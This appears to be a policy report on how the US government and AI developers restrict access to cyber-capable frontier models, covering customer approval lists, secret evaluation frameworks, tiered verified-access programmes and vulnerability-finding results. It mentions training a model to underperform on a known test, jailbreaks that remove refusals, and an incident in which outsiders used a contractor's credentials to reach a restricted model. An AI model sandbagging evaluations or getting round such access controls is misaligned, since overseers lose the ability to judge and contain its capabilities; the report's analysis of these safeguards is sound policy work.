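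The Mythos 5 list had a firmer legal basis. Anthropic was under an export control, and Lutnick's letter of 26 June exempted the listed organisations from it, including their foreign employees. In a statement quoted in AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), Anthropic described the recipients as a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Mythos 5 came back several days before Fable 5, even though it had fewer safeguards. Officials couldn't name Fable 5's users as they could the organisations they trusted with Mythos 5.

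Four days later, Commerce lifted the whole export control, so exemptions were no longer needed. The approvals apparently continued anyway. Anthropic wrote the same day that it was still coordinating with the government to extend Mythos 5 to its other partners, in the United States and abroad.

### What anyone outside can learn about the procedure

| Question | GPT-5.6 Sol | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
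| Legal basis | A government request | Exemption from an export control |
| Who proposed names | OpenAI | Not published |
| Who decided | Not published; two White House offices made the request | Commerce Department |
| Criteria | Not published | Not published, beyond a general description of the recipients |
| Time taken per name | Not published | Not published |
| Reasons for a refusal | Not published | Not published |
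| Appeal | None published | None published |
| Foreign partners | OpenAI planned to add some in the second week | US organisations only at first |

OpenAI did not name its first customers, and the press accounts do not mention officials rejecting anyone. The word "feedback" could therefore mean that officials checked each company's ownership and security and questioned some of the names, or that they glanced at 20 well-known firms and raised no objection.

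It is also unclear who within a customer's organisation an approval covered. A large bank might have 50 security engineers who need the model and thousands of employees who don't. OpenAI offered the preview through its API and its coding product, Codex, and Quartz (2026) reported that it was also available through Amazon's Bedrock cloud service. If officials approved only the company, the company and its cloud provider decided which people and software agents could use the account. There is no public evidence that either list named individuals or set expiry dates.

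Foreign partners fared worst. The European Union had negotiated with Anthropic for weeks over access to Mythos, received an offer in early June and lost it days later because of the export control, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). At the G7 summit, governments also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for certain countries. It would have moved some of these decisions into diplomatic negotiations, but they published no criteria that month.

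### Gold Eagle and the White House's denial

In the week of 13 July the White House launched its vulnerability clearinghouse, Gold Eagle. That Friday CNBC reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the administration was now dictating which companies could get frontier models from Anthropic and OpenAI (relayed in The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*). Until then Anthropic had chosen the members of Project Glasswing, its programme for sharing Mythos with defenders, and OpenAI had chosen those of a similar programme, Daybreak. CNBC's sources said both lists would now need government approval. Quartz (2026), also relaying CNBC, describes Gold Eagle as a central body with authority over which partners join a new model's rollout.

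That would be a much bigger job than the executive order describes. The order assigns software flaws to the clearinghouse and covers how partners are chosen in a different section, where developers "collaborate" with the government. Combining the two has a practical benefit, since whoever coordinates the scanning will want to know who has the best scanner. But whoever runs the clearinghouse would then also control admission to it, and a company that declined to take part could lose access to the models. CNBC's claim about Gold Eagle's authority rests on anonymous sources, so it is weaker evidence than OpenAI's own account of June.

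The White House rejected this account twice. In July an official told Axios that "No such permission is required or granted" and that the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". After CNBC's report an official said that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies take part voluntarily. This second statement can be true even if CNBC was right, because approving a release is different from approving a list of customers. The July statement is harder to reconcile with Altman's memo, since the scope of a release surely includes who receives it.

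The officials have a good legal case for calling the limits voluntary, at least for GPT-5.6. No statute or published order required OpenAI to limit the preview, and it could have launched the model to everyone. But it would have done so two weeks after Commerce had shut down a competitor's models within an evening, so "voluntary" describes the choice it actually faced rather poorly.

### The framework that nobody may read

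Officials finished the framework around the 60-day deadline and reviewed it with companies at the White House on 4 August. The administration does not plan to publish it. The executive order does not require publication, and only the benchmark has to be classified (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes parts of the text, based on accounts from people who had been briefed. The text excludes open models and covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either phrase. During the 30-day review, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and keep detailed logs of who used it. Various officials would carry out the review, with no single agency in charge.

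The logs are the most useful detail because they show that officials can write a concrete rule about access. But that rule covers only the weeks before any partner gets the model. The briefings left open the main questions about the partners, including whether a foreign government could be one. Many companies with less advanced models appeared likely to fall outside the framework, but those the White House had not invited could not find out whether they did. Fortune (2026) reported two days later that the public and much of the industry still did not know which models were covered, what the thresholds were or who the trusted partners were.

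People who disagree about much else criticised the secrecy. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Chris McGuire, the former State Department official, objecting to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. In The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026), Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but saw none for hiding how the programme works. The distinction is useful because someone who knew the exact test could train a model to underperform on it, whereas knowing how to apply for trusted-partner status, what evidence to send and how long a decision takes would not help an attacker. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation filed a freedom-of-information request for the document.

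### Who would do the work

CAISSI, the Commerce centre that tested GPT-5.6, has an annual budget of $10 million. That is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (8 November 2026), which would put the British figure near $80 million. OpenAI says it used more than 700,000 GPU hours, measured in Nvidia's older A100 chips, on automated attempts to break GPT-5.6's safeguards. At $1.50 per chip-hour, those attempts would have cost about $1 million, or a tenth of CAISSI's annual budget. The centre can borrow computing power from developers, and Anthropic has promised some, but doing so makes it dependent on the companies whose models it is testing.

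Its leadership has been unstable too. The administration hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. The head of CAISI's parent institute is now also its acting director. The centre has stopped publishing its findings on the safety of AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why. By then OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A company facing government review benefits from a competent reviewer, if only because a slow one delays its products.

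Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked CAISSI's leaders to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political staff could soften or suppress the centre's findings, while others think that being closer to the president could bring it influence and money. Both could happen, but the critics' concern is more serious for a customer list, because an outsider who can't see the test results can't tell whether a model was held back for its hacking ability or for some other reason.

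Even a well-funded CAISSI would cover only half of the task, because its staff test models. The other half is deciding whether a particular water company or software vendor should have one, which takes different skills, such as tracing ownership, checking how well the company protects its accounts and asking intelligence agencies about it. The executive order gives the decision on covered models to the NSA's director and only a consulting role to CAISSI's parent institute, and it doesn't assign anyone to investigate proposed partners. A handful of officials can manage 20 names by telephone, but handling tens of thousands of hospitals, utilities and independent researchers would require forms, case officers and a database.

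The administration's additions since September have mostly been high-level. Trump asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and the administration has not said how it will monitor them. He has since formally established a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, and asked his council of science and technology advisers for a report on risks. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice sees the appointments of Clayton and the Pentagon's Emil Michael as an effort to treat model safety as a security matter that calls for discretion and secrecy. If he is right, the government is now less likely to publish criteria for customers.

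### How the United States licenses people to handle dangerous pathogens

The US government already restricts access to some dangerous materials to named people. The Federal Select Agent Program, which took its present form under a 2002 bioterrorism law, controls the possession, use and transfer of several dozen pathogens and toxins, including anthrax and Ebola virus. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture run it together. A little over 200 organisations are registered, and the FBI assesses several thousand people a year.

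A laboratory that wants to work with anthrax must register, listing the agent, the rooms, the kind of work and the people. The registration lasts at most three years. The laboratory must also submit each person for a security risk assessment, in which the FBI checks them against grounds for exclusion set by Congress. These include a serious criminal conviction, unlawful drug use, membership of a terrorist organisation, and citizenship of a country that the United States designates as a sponsor of terrorism, unless the person is a lawful permanent resident. Each person's approval expires after three years. For the most dangerous agents, the laboratory must itself assess staff before they start and keep watching for warning signs.

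Inspectors may come without notice. The laboratory has to keep records of its stocks and of who entered which room, and report any theft, loss or release. An organisation can appeal if officials deny or revoke its registration, and a person can appeal if refused access. Civil fines run up to $250,000 for an individual and $500,000 for an organisation, before adjustment for inflation, and possessing a listed agent without registration is punishable by up to five years in prison.

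Under the pathogen rules, an organisation sends names to the government and waits for an answer, as OpenAI did in June. But a microbiologist can read the grounds for refusal before she applies, and she knows who will decide and where to appeal, whereas OpenAI's customers knew none of this. Congress wrote the pathogen rules after anthrax letters killed five people in 2001, and agencies have had more than two decades to refine them. It would be unfair to expect the same of a list that officials put together in June, but the administration had time to publish the grounds for refusal, which takes only days.

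The pathogen programme has flaws. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2017 that it was not fully independent, because it oversees laboratories belonging to the CDC and the Department of Agriculture, the agencies that run it. In 2015 the Pentagon discovered that a registered and inspected Army facility in Utah had for years shipped live anthrax spores that its staff believed were dead. A licence shows that its holder has met the conditions, but even a careful holder can make mistakes.

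The programme is also strong partly because it controls a physical material. Anthrax is stored in a known place, where an inspector can check the vials against the inventory. An AI model's users receive text, which they can easily copy, so a similar programme for AI would have to rely more on usage records and individual logins. It would also have to approve users faster, because a laboratory can wait weeks for a new employee's clearance, but a company under attack may need a model that night.

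### What the European Commission can and cannot do

The European Union's regulator has power over models, but companies choose their own customers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on providers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require a provider to reduce a serious risk. It can also require the provider to restrict the model's availability on the EU market, withdraw it or recall it. If a provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

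None of these powers refers to a class of user, and the act contains no procedure for approving customers. A lawyer might argue that "restricting" a model's availability could mean withdrawing it from everyone except hospitals, but this would stretch a provision written about products and markets. The Commission has a better, indirect route. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists limiting API access to vetted users as an example of a safety measure. If a provider under investigation offered to do that, the Commission could make the promise binding. The provider would still have to choose the users and verify their identities.

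The Commission can use these powers to keep Mythos 5 out of the EU market, but Europe's problem in June was a lack of access. The AI Act gives the Commission no way to make an American company supply a model that the US government has told it to withhold.

### The case for public control, and the objections

Someone has to choose who gets a dangerous model first, and before June the companies made that choice alone. It determined which banks and power companies could find and fix flaws in their systems before attackers had similar tools. A developer has commercial reasons to put its largest customers first, and it can't see intelligence about who really controls an applicant. Officials can see that intelligence, and they answer to voters and Congress. The Center for American Progress, a think tank that strongly opposes the present system, accepts in *The Trump Administration Has Created a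 De Facto Licensing System* that the executive may sometimes need to restrict a model, and that another administration might have acted similarly over Mythos. The argument for a public role is good, but it supports a decision under known rules much better than it supports private feedback on a private list.

The obvious danger is favouritism. The think tank imagines officials naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but leaving out the Democratic one, or holding back one company's model while allowing the release of a competitor's in which the president's family has invested. These examples are hypothetical, and there is no public evidence that anyone bought or pleaded for a place on the June lists. Defenders can also point out that OpenAI, not the White House, proposed the names for GPT-5.6. But Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, complained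 of "No law. No process. No oversight", and nobody can show that her concern is unfounded without seeing the names. Officials could publish a list once the model is on general sale, when it would be of little use to an attacker but would still let journalists see who had received early access.

The complaint about delay came largely from Trump's own side. David Sacks, who had defended the action against Anthropic, warned that restricting access to American models would depart from the president's strategy for winning the AI race "at our peril", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). On the day of CNBC's report, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which matched or beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark. But one benchmark isn't enough to establish that Kimi K3 is as good at hacking. The GPT-5.6 preview also lasted only 13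 days, and companies sometimes stage releases without being asked, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in April. A delay of that length is worth accepting if officials use it to find a serious weakness. The greater harm would come from not knowing how long the next delay will last. The order sets no limit on the partner stage, so companies can't plan around it.

People left off a list may lose more than the developer does. OpenAI objected that the process kept the best tools from cyber defenders and foreign partners who needed them. Chatham House adds that shutting out allied governments' safety institutes weakens the shared evidence that countries would need in a crisis. The clearinghouse partly addresses this. If listed organisations scan widely used software and distribute the patches, a rural hospital benefits without using the model, as does a hospital in France. But this does little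 for the hospital's own badly configured network, which nobody on the list has a reason to examine. The executive order directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get tools, including covered models where appropriate. Chatham House, however, described the first Mythos 5 recipients as big companies and agencies.

Leverage over the developers is the most troubling of the four problems, because officials can influence a company without refusing it anything. A company that needs goodwill for its next release may hesitate to criticise the administration or turn down a military contract. The Center for American Progress fears that officials could secretly demand changes to a model's output as a condition of release, and the Cato Institute worries that they could punish a company whose model they consider "too woke". The White House replies that companies decide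 for themselves. Altman described his talks as collaborative, but a chief executive who expects to need the same officials again in a few months would probably say that even if it were untrue.

Both think tanks, from opposite ends of American politics, want written limits on the government's power. Anthropic, too, has called for strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers and for a durable, transparent process. The Center for American Progress would let the executive restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, court review and a possible override by Congress. It cites the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts at some of this. Such a law would slow officials somewhat, since they would have to give reasons that a judge could read. It could still let them act first in an emergency and explain within days, which would have been enough in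 June.

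## Verified-access programmes for cybersecurity work

OpenAI and Anthropic run verified-access programmes for people who defend computer systems. These are the most developed attempts so far to reserve an AI ability for one profession. To run them, the companies already do much of the administration that a government customer list would need if it grew from 20 names to thousands.

Both companies check the user because the request alone often doesn't show what the user intends. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code". This request could come from a programmer about to repair her own software or from a thief who has stolen someone else's, and a filter that checks only the wording has to treat them alike.

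### How the programmes grew

OpenAI began with a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber, launched in February 2026 alongside its model GPT-5.3-Codex. The company had trained the model to refuse plainly malicious requests, such as requests to steal passwords, and ran classifiers to detect suspicious activity. Both measures also hindered legitimate security work. Under the pilot, individuals could verify their identity online to get fewer refusals, and a limited set of organisations could get access to more permissive models.

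Two months later, Anthropic took the opposite approach and held back a whole model, Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions more than 40 other organisations. They were given access to the model to search for flaws in their own software and in open-source software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage.

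A week after that, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a specially trained version of GPT-5.4 for customers in the highest tiers. OpenAI said it was widening the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Two days later, its *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) listed participants, mostly large banks and security vendors. In May OpenAI offered GPT-5.5-Cyber to a limited group of defenders of critical infrastructure. It also ran Daybreak, its counterpart to Glasswing. Daybreak's partners reportedly needed government approval from July.

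In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Glasswing, bringing the total to roughly 200. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that a successful attack on any of the new partners' code could be catastrophic, and that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This criterion admits the maker of a hospital's software but not the hospital. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need such tools, but said it was keeping them out because neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards good enough for general release. A week later it nonetheless released the filtered Fable 5 to the public.

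Anthropic had also been running a second scheme, the Cyber Verification Program, which gave vetted security teams looser safeguards on its less powerful Opus and Sonnet models. On 6 October it merged the two schemes under the name Cyber Verification Program and opened its Mythos models to approved applicants in every tier.

### How one model gives different users different answers

A developer can train a second version of a model to refuse less and let only approved accounts use it. It can also run a single version for everyone and vary how strict the surrounding classifiers are for each account. OpenAI does both. Its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares responses to the same prompts at different access levels.

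In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. If the user is an ordinary customer, either a classifier flags the request or GPT-5.5 declines and offers harmless help, such as a program that checks whether a site runs an affected version. If the user has Trusted Access, the same model writes the exploit and a vulnerable server to try it on. In a second example, the user asks for the exploit to be tested against a live address. GPT-5.5 declines this even for the trusted customer, but GPT-5.5-Cyber carries out the attack and reports that it has compromised a test service. Because OpenAI chose these examples, they illustrate how it wants each access level to work but don't measure how reliably the levels work that way.

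OpenAI says it trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive than GPT-5.5, and does not intend it to be much more capable. Approved users therefore mostly get fewer refusals, which a good jailbreak of ordinary GPT-5.5 would probably also achieve. The earlier GPT-5.4-Cyber did add the ability to analyse programs for flaws without seeing their source code, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4-Cyber model for vetted security pros* (2026).

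Access to a separate version of the model is simple to define, since an account either can call it or can't. But the developer has to test and guard another set of weights, and anyone who stole them would have a model that already refuses less. Classifier settings are easier to adjust, and a developer can loosen them for one team and tighten them again the same day. However, changing them doesn't remove the refusals trained into the model, so the model may still refuse a request that the classifier allows. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), which contains the company's full rules, warns approved customers to expect some classifier blocks and some model refusals.

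Anthropic adjusts the safeguards by account. After it approves a company, an administrator there creates a workspace, which is a separate area of the company's account with its own members. The administrator then turns the programme on for that workspace only. Anthropic applies looser cybersecurity safeguards to requests from the workspace's members and the usual ones to requests from the rest of the company. Safeguards on biology and other subjects stay the same for everyone.

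Anthropic tested the arrangement with Claude Opus 5.5 on CyScenarioBench, a set of ten challenges in which a model has to plan and carry out a cyber operation in several stages. It made five attempts at each challenge under each setting. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) gives the results:

- Without approval, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt.
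- In the lowest tier, Defense Access, they blocked 46 attempts at some point, and the other four succeeded.
- In the middle tier, Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34.

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reports that the model succeeds 67.6% of the time without safeguards, which is almost the same as the middle tier's 34 out of 50. So for operations like these, the middle tier's classifiers provide no protection, and Anthropic has to rely on vetting members and monitoring what they do. The lowest tier does block most offensive work. But every challenge in the benchmark is an attack, so the test can't show how often the safeguards block defenders doing permitted work. Neither news report mentions anyone trying to jailbreak the safeguards, which is what a malicious member would do.

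### Who may join each of Anthropic's tiers

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Also attacking systems with the owner's permission, and writing exploits and attack tools | Also attack tests on critical systems such as power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers |
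| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks | None |

The tiers are divided by task, but one piece of work can fall under two tiers. The engineer at the electricity company who wants an exploit to test a patch is both confirming a vulnerability, which falls under Defense Access, and developing an exploit, which falls under Red Team Access. Anthropic thinks Defense Access suits most operators of critical infrastructure and reserves Specialized Access for teams that attack such systems to test them, so running a power grid would not in itself qualify her company for the top tier.

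#### Proof

An individual who applies for Defense Access must show a physical government identity document, and Anthropic may ask for a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. Both kinds of applicant describe their security work.

The evidence required for Red Team Access depends on the kind of applicant. An established testing firm needs one piece of evidence in its own name, such as membership of FIRST (an international forum of incident-response teams), accreditation from a body like CREST, or a recent credit in the public CVE catalogue of known vulnerabilities. A smaller firm without any of these can qualify if it has been registered for at least a year, publishes information about its services, employs two testers with recognised certificates and can produce a recent report or client reference. A company's in-house red team, the employees who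 simulate attacks, has to show that the company runs a serious security programme, that someone with authority over a system approves each test in advance, and that the team has certificates, public research or a past report. Government red teams must meet similar requirements but don't have to show evidence of a security programme.

No official body certifies security researchers, so Anthropic accepts evidence from various existing organisations. It prefers links to public registers and usually rejects a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot. This approach is probably the most reusable part of the programme. However, most of the credentials show skill, and a skilled criminal may also have a CVE credit. The background checks that Anthropic requires in the upper two tiers are better evidence of character, but the employer carries them out and Anthropic relies on the employer's word.

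#### Security controls

Every organisation must also attest that it takes certain precautions. For Defense Access, these are multi-factor login, which requires something besides a password, and replacing API keys at least every seven days. An API key works like a long password that a program sends with each request, and anyone who copies it can use it until it expires. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will no longer allow static or long-lived keys. Anthropic recommends workload identity federation, in which the customer's own computer system confirms a program's identity each time the program runs, and the program receives a short-lived credential. From the same date, users will need a phishing-resistant login, such as a hardware key that does not work on a fake website.

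The upper tiers already require that kind of login, as well as company email accounts, company-controlled devices, limits on outgoing network connections and the background checks. Specialized Access adds a single company-wide login system and protection against malware. Anthropic can check a few of these conditions itself. Its developer console keeps a workspace inactive until the key settings are right, and for the upper tiers it requires API keys to be turned off altogether.

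The caps are also enforced automatically. An approved customer can add people without applying again, but in the upper tiers the new users must belong to the team named in its application. In the console, every account administrator also counts towards the cap. If a company exceeds the cap, all its workspaces lose access until it removes someone. The small-business "Team" plan can't limit access to particular users, so everyone on the account gets Defense Access, including staff who don't work in security.

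#### Records and reviews

Members have to let Anthropic keep their data so that it can look for misuse. Organisations that already have permission to use its Fable or Mythos models with zero data retention may keep that arrangement for internal work. An option due later in the autumn will let eligible companies store the records in cloud systems they control. Amazon's Bedrock cloud service doesn't yet support human review of automated safety flags, which the programme requires by default, so for now only customers with the zero-retention exemption can use the programme there.

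Anthropic says Red Team reviews are taking longer than two weeks because of high demand. An applicant who qualifies for a lower tier gets that tier while waiting. A refused applicant can apply again after seven days, but the rules describe no appeal to anyone else. Anthropic may also narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies.

Anthropic reviews each Specialized Access application "in depth in collaboration with the US government", but does not name an agency or explain whether officials can refuse an applicant. A foreign grid operator that wants this top, least restricted tier therefore needs at least the cooperation of American officials. Existing Glasswing members went straight into the tier and need no new approval for the models they already use. Anthropic had picked many of them because their code was important, which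 is a different test from the one it now applies to new applicants, so some existing members might not qualify today.

#### Activity that stays forbidden

In all three tiers, Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious purpose. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic also keeps real-time blocks in Red Team Access on acts such as deploying ransomware. The ban on requests with a stated malicious purpose will catch only criminals careless enough to state one, but it gives Anthropic a clear reason to remove them.

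### Why customers' customers can't prompt the model

Approval covers a member's work on its own systems. A security firm that wants to use Claude for clients has to get a separate approval for each service or product. Anthropic accepts managed services, in which the firm's staff operate the model and give the client only finished work they have reviewed. It also accepts products for defensive work if their users can neither direct the model nor see its raw output. It doesn't yet take applications for products that let customers write their own prompts.

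Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that a malicious person has little chance to steer the model towards harm if they receive only a patch or a security alert and can't talk to the model directly. The company's own scanning product, for example, runs Mythos 5 over a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs, without giving the customer access to the model.

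If a product can only produce patches, its maker needs to know much less about who uses it, which removes part of the identity problem. The product still has to confirm that the customer owns the code, because a list of flaws in stolen code would help an attacker. Chatbots and autonomous agents have a wider range of outputs, so Anthropic would have to know who is using them through the vendor. Ordinary resellers present the same difficulty.

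### OpenAI's checks compared with Anthropic's

Individuals apply to OpenAI's Trusted Access Program on a web page, while companies apply through their account representative, according to SecureWorld's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.4-Cyber, Expands Trusted Access Program* (2026). The software developer Willison writes in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that individuals submit a photo of a government identity document, which the verification company Persona processes.

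Both companies ask individuals for much the same thing at the entry level. An identity document shows who somebody is but not what she does for a living. It is still useful because a company can ban a person it has identified and the police can find her, which should deter some people from trying. In April, OpenAI promised "clear, objective criteria" and more automation over time. Anthropic goes further in practice by publishing a list of acceptable evidence, so an applicant can tell beforehand whether she is likely to pass.

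Since 1 June OpenAI has required individual members who use its most permissive cyber models to switch on Advanced Account Security, its phishing-resistant login protection. Organisations may instead attest that their own login system has equivalent protection. Anthropic applies a similar rule to its two upper tiers and will extend it to Defense Access in December. These logins are good at stopping a stranger who has tricked a member out of a password, but they don't stop members from sharing access.

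Both companies are uneasy about use that leaves no records. OpenAI warned in April that it might limit zero data retention for permissive models, especially for customers who reach them through another company's platform, where OpenAI may not be able to see who is using the model or for what purpose.

### A worked example of screening errors

No check is perfect, and the cost of its mistakes depends on how many attackers apply. Suppose that 10,000 people apply to a programme and 50 of them are malicious. The check stops 90% of the malicious applicants and wrongly refuses 5% of the honest ones. (All these figures are invented.)

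$$50 \times 0.10 = 5 \text{ attackers admitted}, \qquad 9{,}950 \times 0.05 \approx 498 \text{ honest applicants refused}$$

The check has turned away 45 attackers, but it has refused 11 honest people for each attacker. The programme now has about 9,457 members, five of whom are malicious (roughly one in 1,900).

Monitoring has to find those five malicious members. Suppose an automated system flags 80% of malicious members and 1% of honest ones in a month. It will flag four attackers and about 95 honest members, and miss the fifth attacker. If each case takes two hours to review, the 99 cases are about five weeks' work for one person every month. A stricter system might catch the fifth attacker too, but if it flagged 5% of honest members, the reviewers would have more than 470 innocent cases to read.

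Letting refused applicants apply again reduces wrongful refusals but admits more attackers. If they all returned after a week and the check's mistakes were independent of the first round, it would admit 95% of the honest ones, leaving about 25 shut out, and let in four or five more attackers. Real mistakes are not independent, since someone with no public record of security work will probably fail twice for the same reason, and an attacker may have learnt what to fake. To protect honest applicants, a regulator would do better to have a person review new evidence than to rerun the same check.

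An admitted attacker can do more in some tiers than in others. On Anthropic's benchmark, the model completed 8% of attempts with Defense Access, the lowest tier, and 68% with Red Team Access, the middle tier, so one attacker in the middle tier may matter more than several in the lowest. That difference justifies a two-week review for Red Team Access and a two-day review for Defense Access, but the shorter review is adequate only while the classifiers continue to work.

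### The contractor incident

In April, outsiders reportedly got into the most restricted programme without passing any check. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), citing documents and a person familiar with the matter, reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced its limited release. One of them worked for a contractor that did evaluation work for Anthropic. The group got in with that person's credentials, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), though Fortune (2026) notes that this was only part of the method.

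Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access to its Mythos model "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It saw no indication that the activity had spread beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. According to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026), an anonymous source said the group that gained access did not use the model for hacking. The access itself is better supported, because Bloomberg also saw screenshots and a live demonstration.

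If the reports are right, vetting the 50 or so partners more carefully would have made no difference, because the weakness was at a supplier. A phishing-resistant login might not have helped if the contractor's employee took part willingly. Company-controlled devices and limits on network connections would have made sharing access harder, and Anthropic's October rules require both from customers in the upper tiers. A regulator would want the same conditions to apply to the developer's contractors and evaluators, who often get a model before customers do.

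### What the programmes have achieved so far

In their announcements, neither company says how many people have applied, or how many it has refused or removed for misuse. OpenAI's April figure of "thousands" of individuals was an aim at the time. Without counts of applications, refusals and removals, outsiders cannot estimate the error rates in the example above, or tell whether refusals usually result from a real concern or a missing document.

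Anthropic has published much more about what its partners found. In the first month they reported more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities, and Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, according to Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws*. By October the company counted at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities from partners and another 5,500 from its own scans of open-source software. More than 33,000 of the total were rated high or critical. The partner figure comes from only 33 reports, and ETV Bharat notes that the organisations sorted their findings in different ways. Anthropic believes the true impact is at least five times higher, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, but that is a guess about partners who did not supply figures.

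Repairs have come much more slowly. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026), over 9,300 patches had been released by October, or about 7% of the vulnerabilities found. A public dashboard covers open-source software. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to maintainers and knew of 97 patches (Coopersmith, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, 2026). By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 flaws and knew of 629 patches (Anthropic, 2026), so the share of reported flaws with a known patch had risen from 6% to 12%.

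Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, found a far lower rate in a report of 9 November, which Infosecurity Magazine (2026) summarises. He counted 217 fixed vulnerabilities in Anthropic's public ledger against 37,966 findings, or about 0.6%. Most of the gap between 12% and 0.6% comes from the choice of denominator. The 37,966 findings are candidates, most of which no outside expert has reviewed, and maintainers can't fix a flaw before they hear of it. As a share of the flaws reported, 217 would be about 4%.

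The rest of the gap is harder to explain. Anthropic's dashboard and its ledger give different counts of the flaws maintainers have fixed. They already differed in September, when Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 202 in the ledger and 421 on the dashboard. He also found that, among findings whose severity both Claude and the maintainers had assessed, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. Anthropic's headline counts of serious flaws should probably be reduced by a similar proportion wherever they rely on the model's own ratings.

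The ledger covers open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers, so it leaves out fixes that large companies make to their own products. Anthropic said in its May update that the latest release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company and Glasswing partner, contained over five times as many patches as usual. Firms with paid security teams seem to have coped considerably better than volunteers.

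These figures are relevant to whether access should be restricted at all. Anthropic wanted to give defenders time to repair their software before similar models became common, and in June it expected many other companies to have one within six to 12 months. Flaws found but not fixed by then will still be open to attack. Approving more users will mostly add to the queue unless the programmes also pay for people to check reports and write patches.

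### Complaints and replies

Maintainers have complained most about the workload. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains cURL, a tool that many programs use to transfer data, received 45 reports from Anthropic. He had examined 34 by early November and found that 19 described no vulnerability and confirmed six as low in severity. In the spring, some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to slow down. Garrity argues that Glasswing is shifting the work of sorting reports onto the people it was supposed to help.

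Anthropic agrees that human review is the bottleneck. It pays six outside firms to check findings before it reports them, and by its count they confirm 94.2% of those they examine. That figure excludes reports that Anthropic sends without an outside check, and it includes real bugs that somebody had already reported or that the maintainer won't fix, which helps explain why it differs from Stenberg's experience. In October the company launched a scanner that maintainers can run on request, sorting the results themselves. It had earlier set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security, but these pay for more use of the model and don't give volunteers the time they lack. Anthropic did not answer Infosecurity Magazine's questions about the November report before publication.

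In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (June 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that the company withheld details and expected people to trust it. He also flatly denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. If he were right about that, there would be little point in restricting it, but some independent evidence contradicts him. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated network attacks from start to finish. His complaint about secrecy is stronger. Anthropic partly answers it with its ledger, which lists a coded fingerprint of each finding so that, once the company publishes the details, anyone can check that it hasn't altered them. Anthropic can't reveal more about an unpatched flaw without helping attackers, but it could publish how it selects and refuses users without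 that risk.

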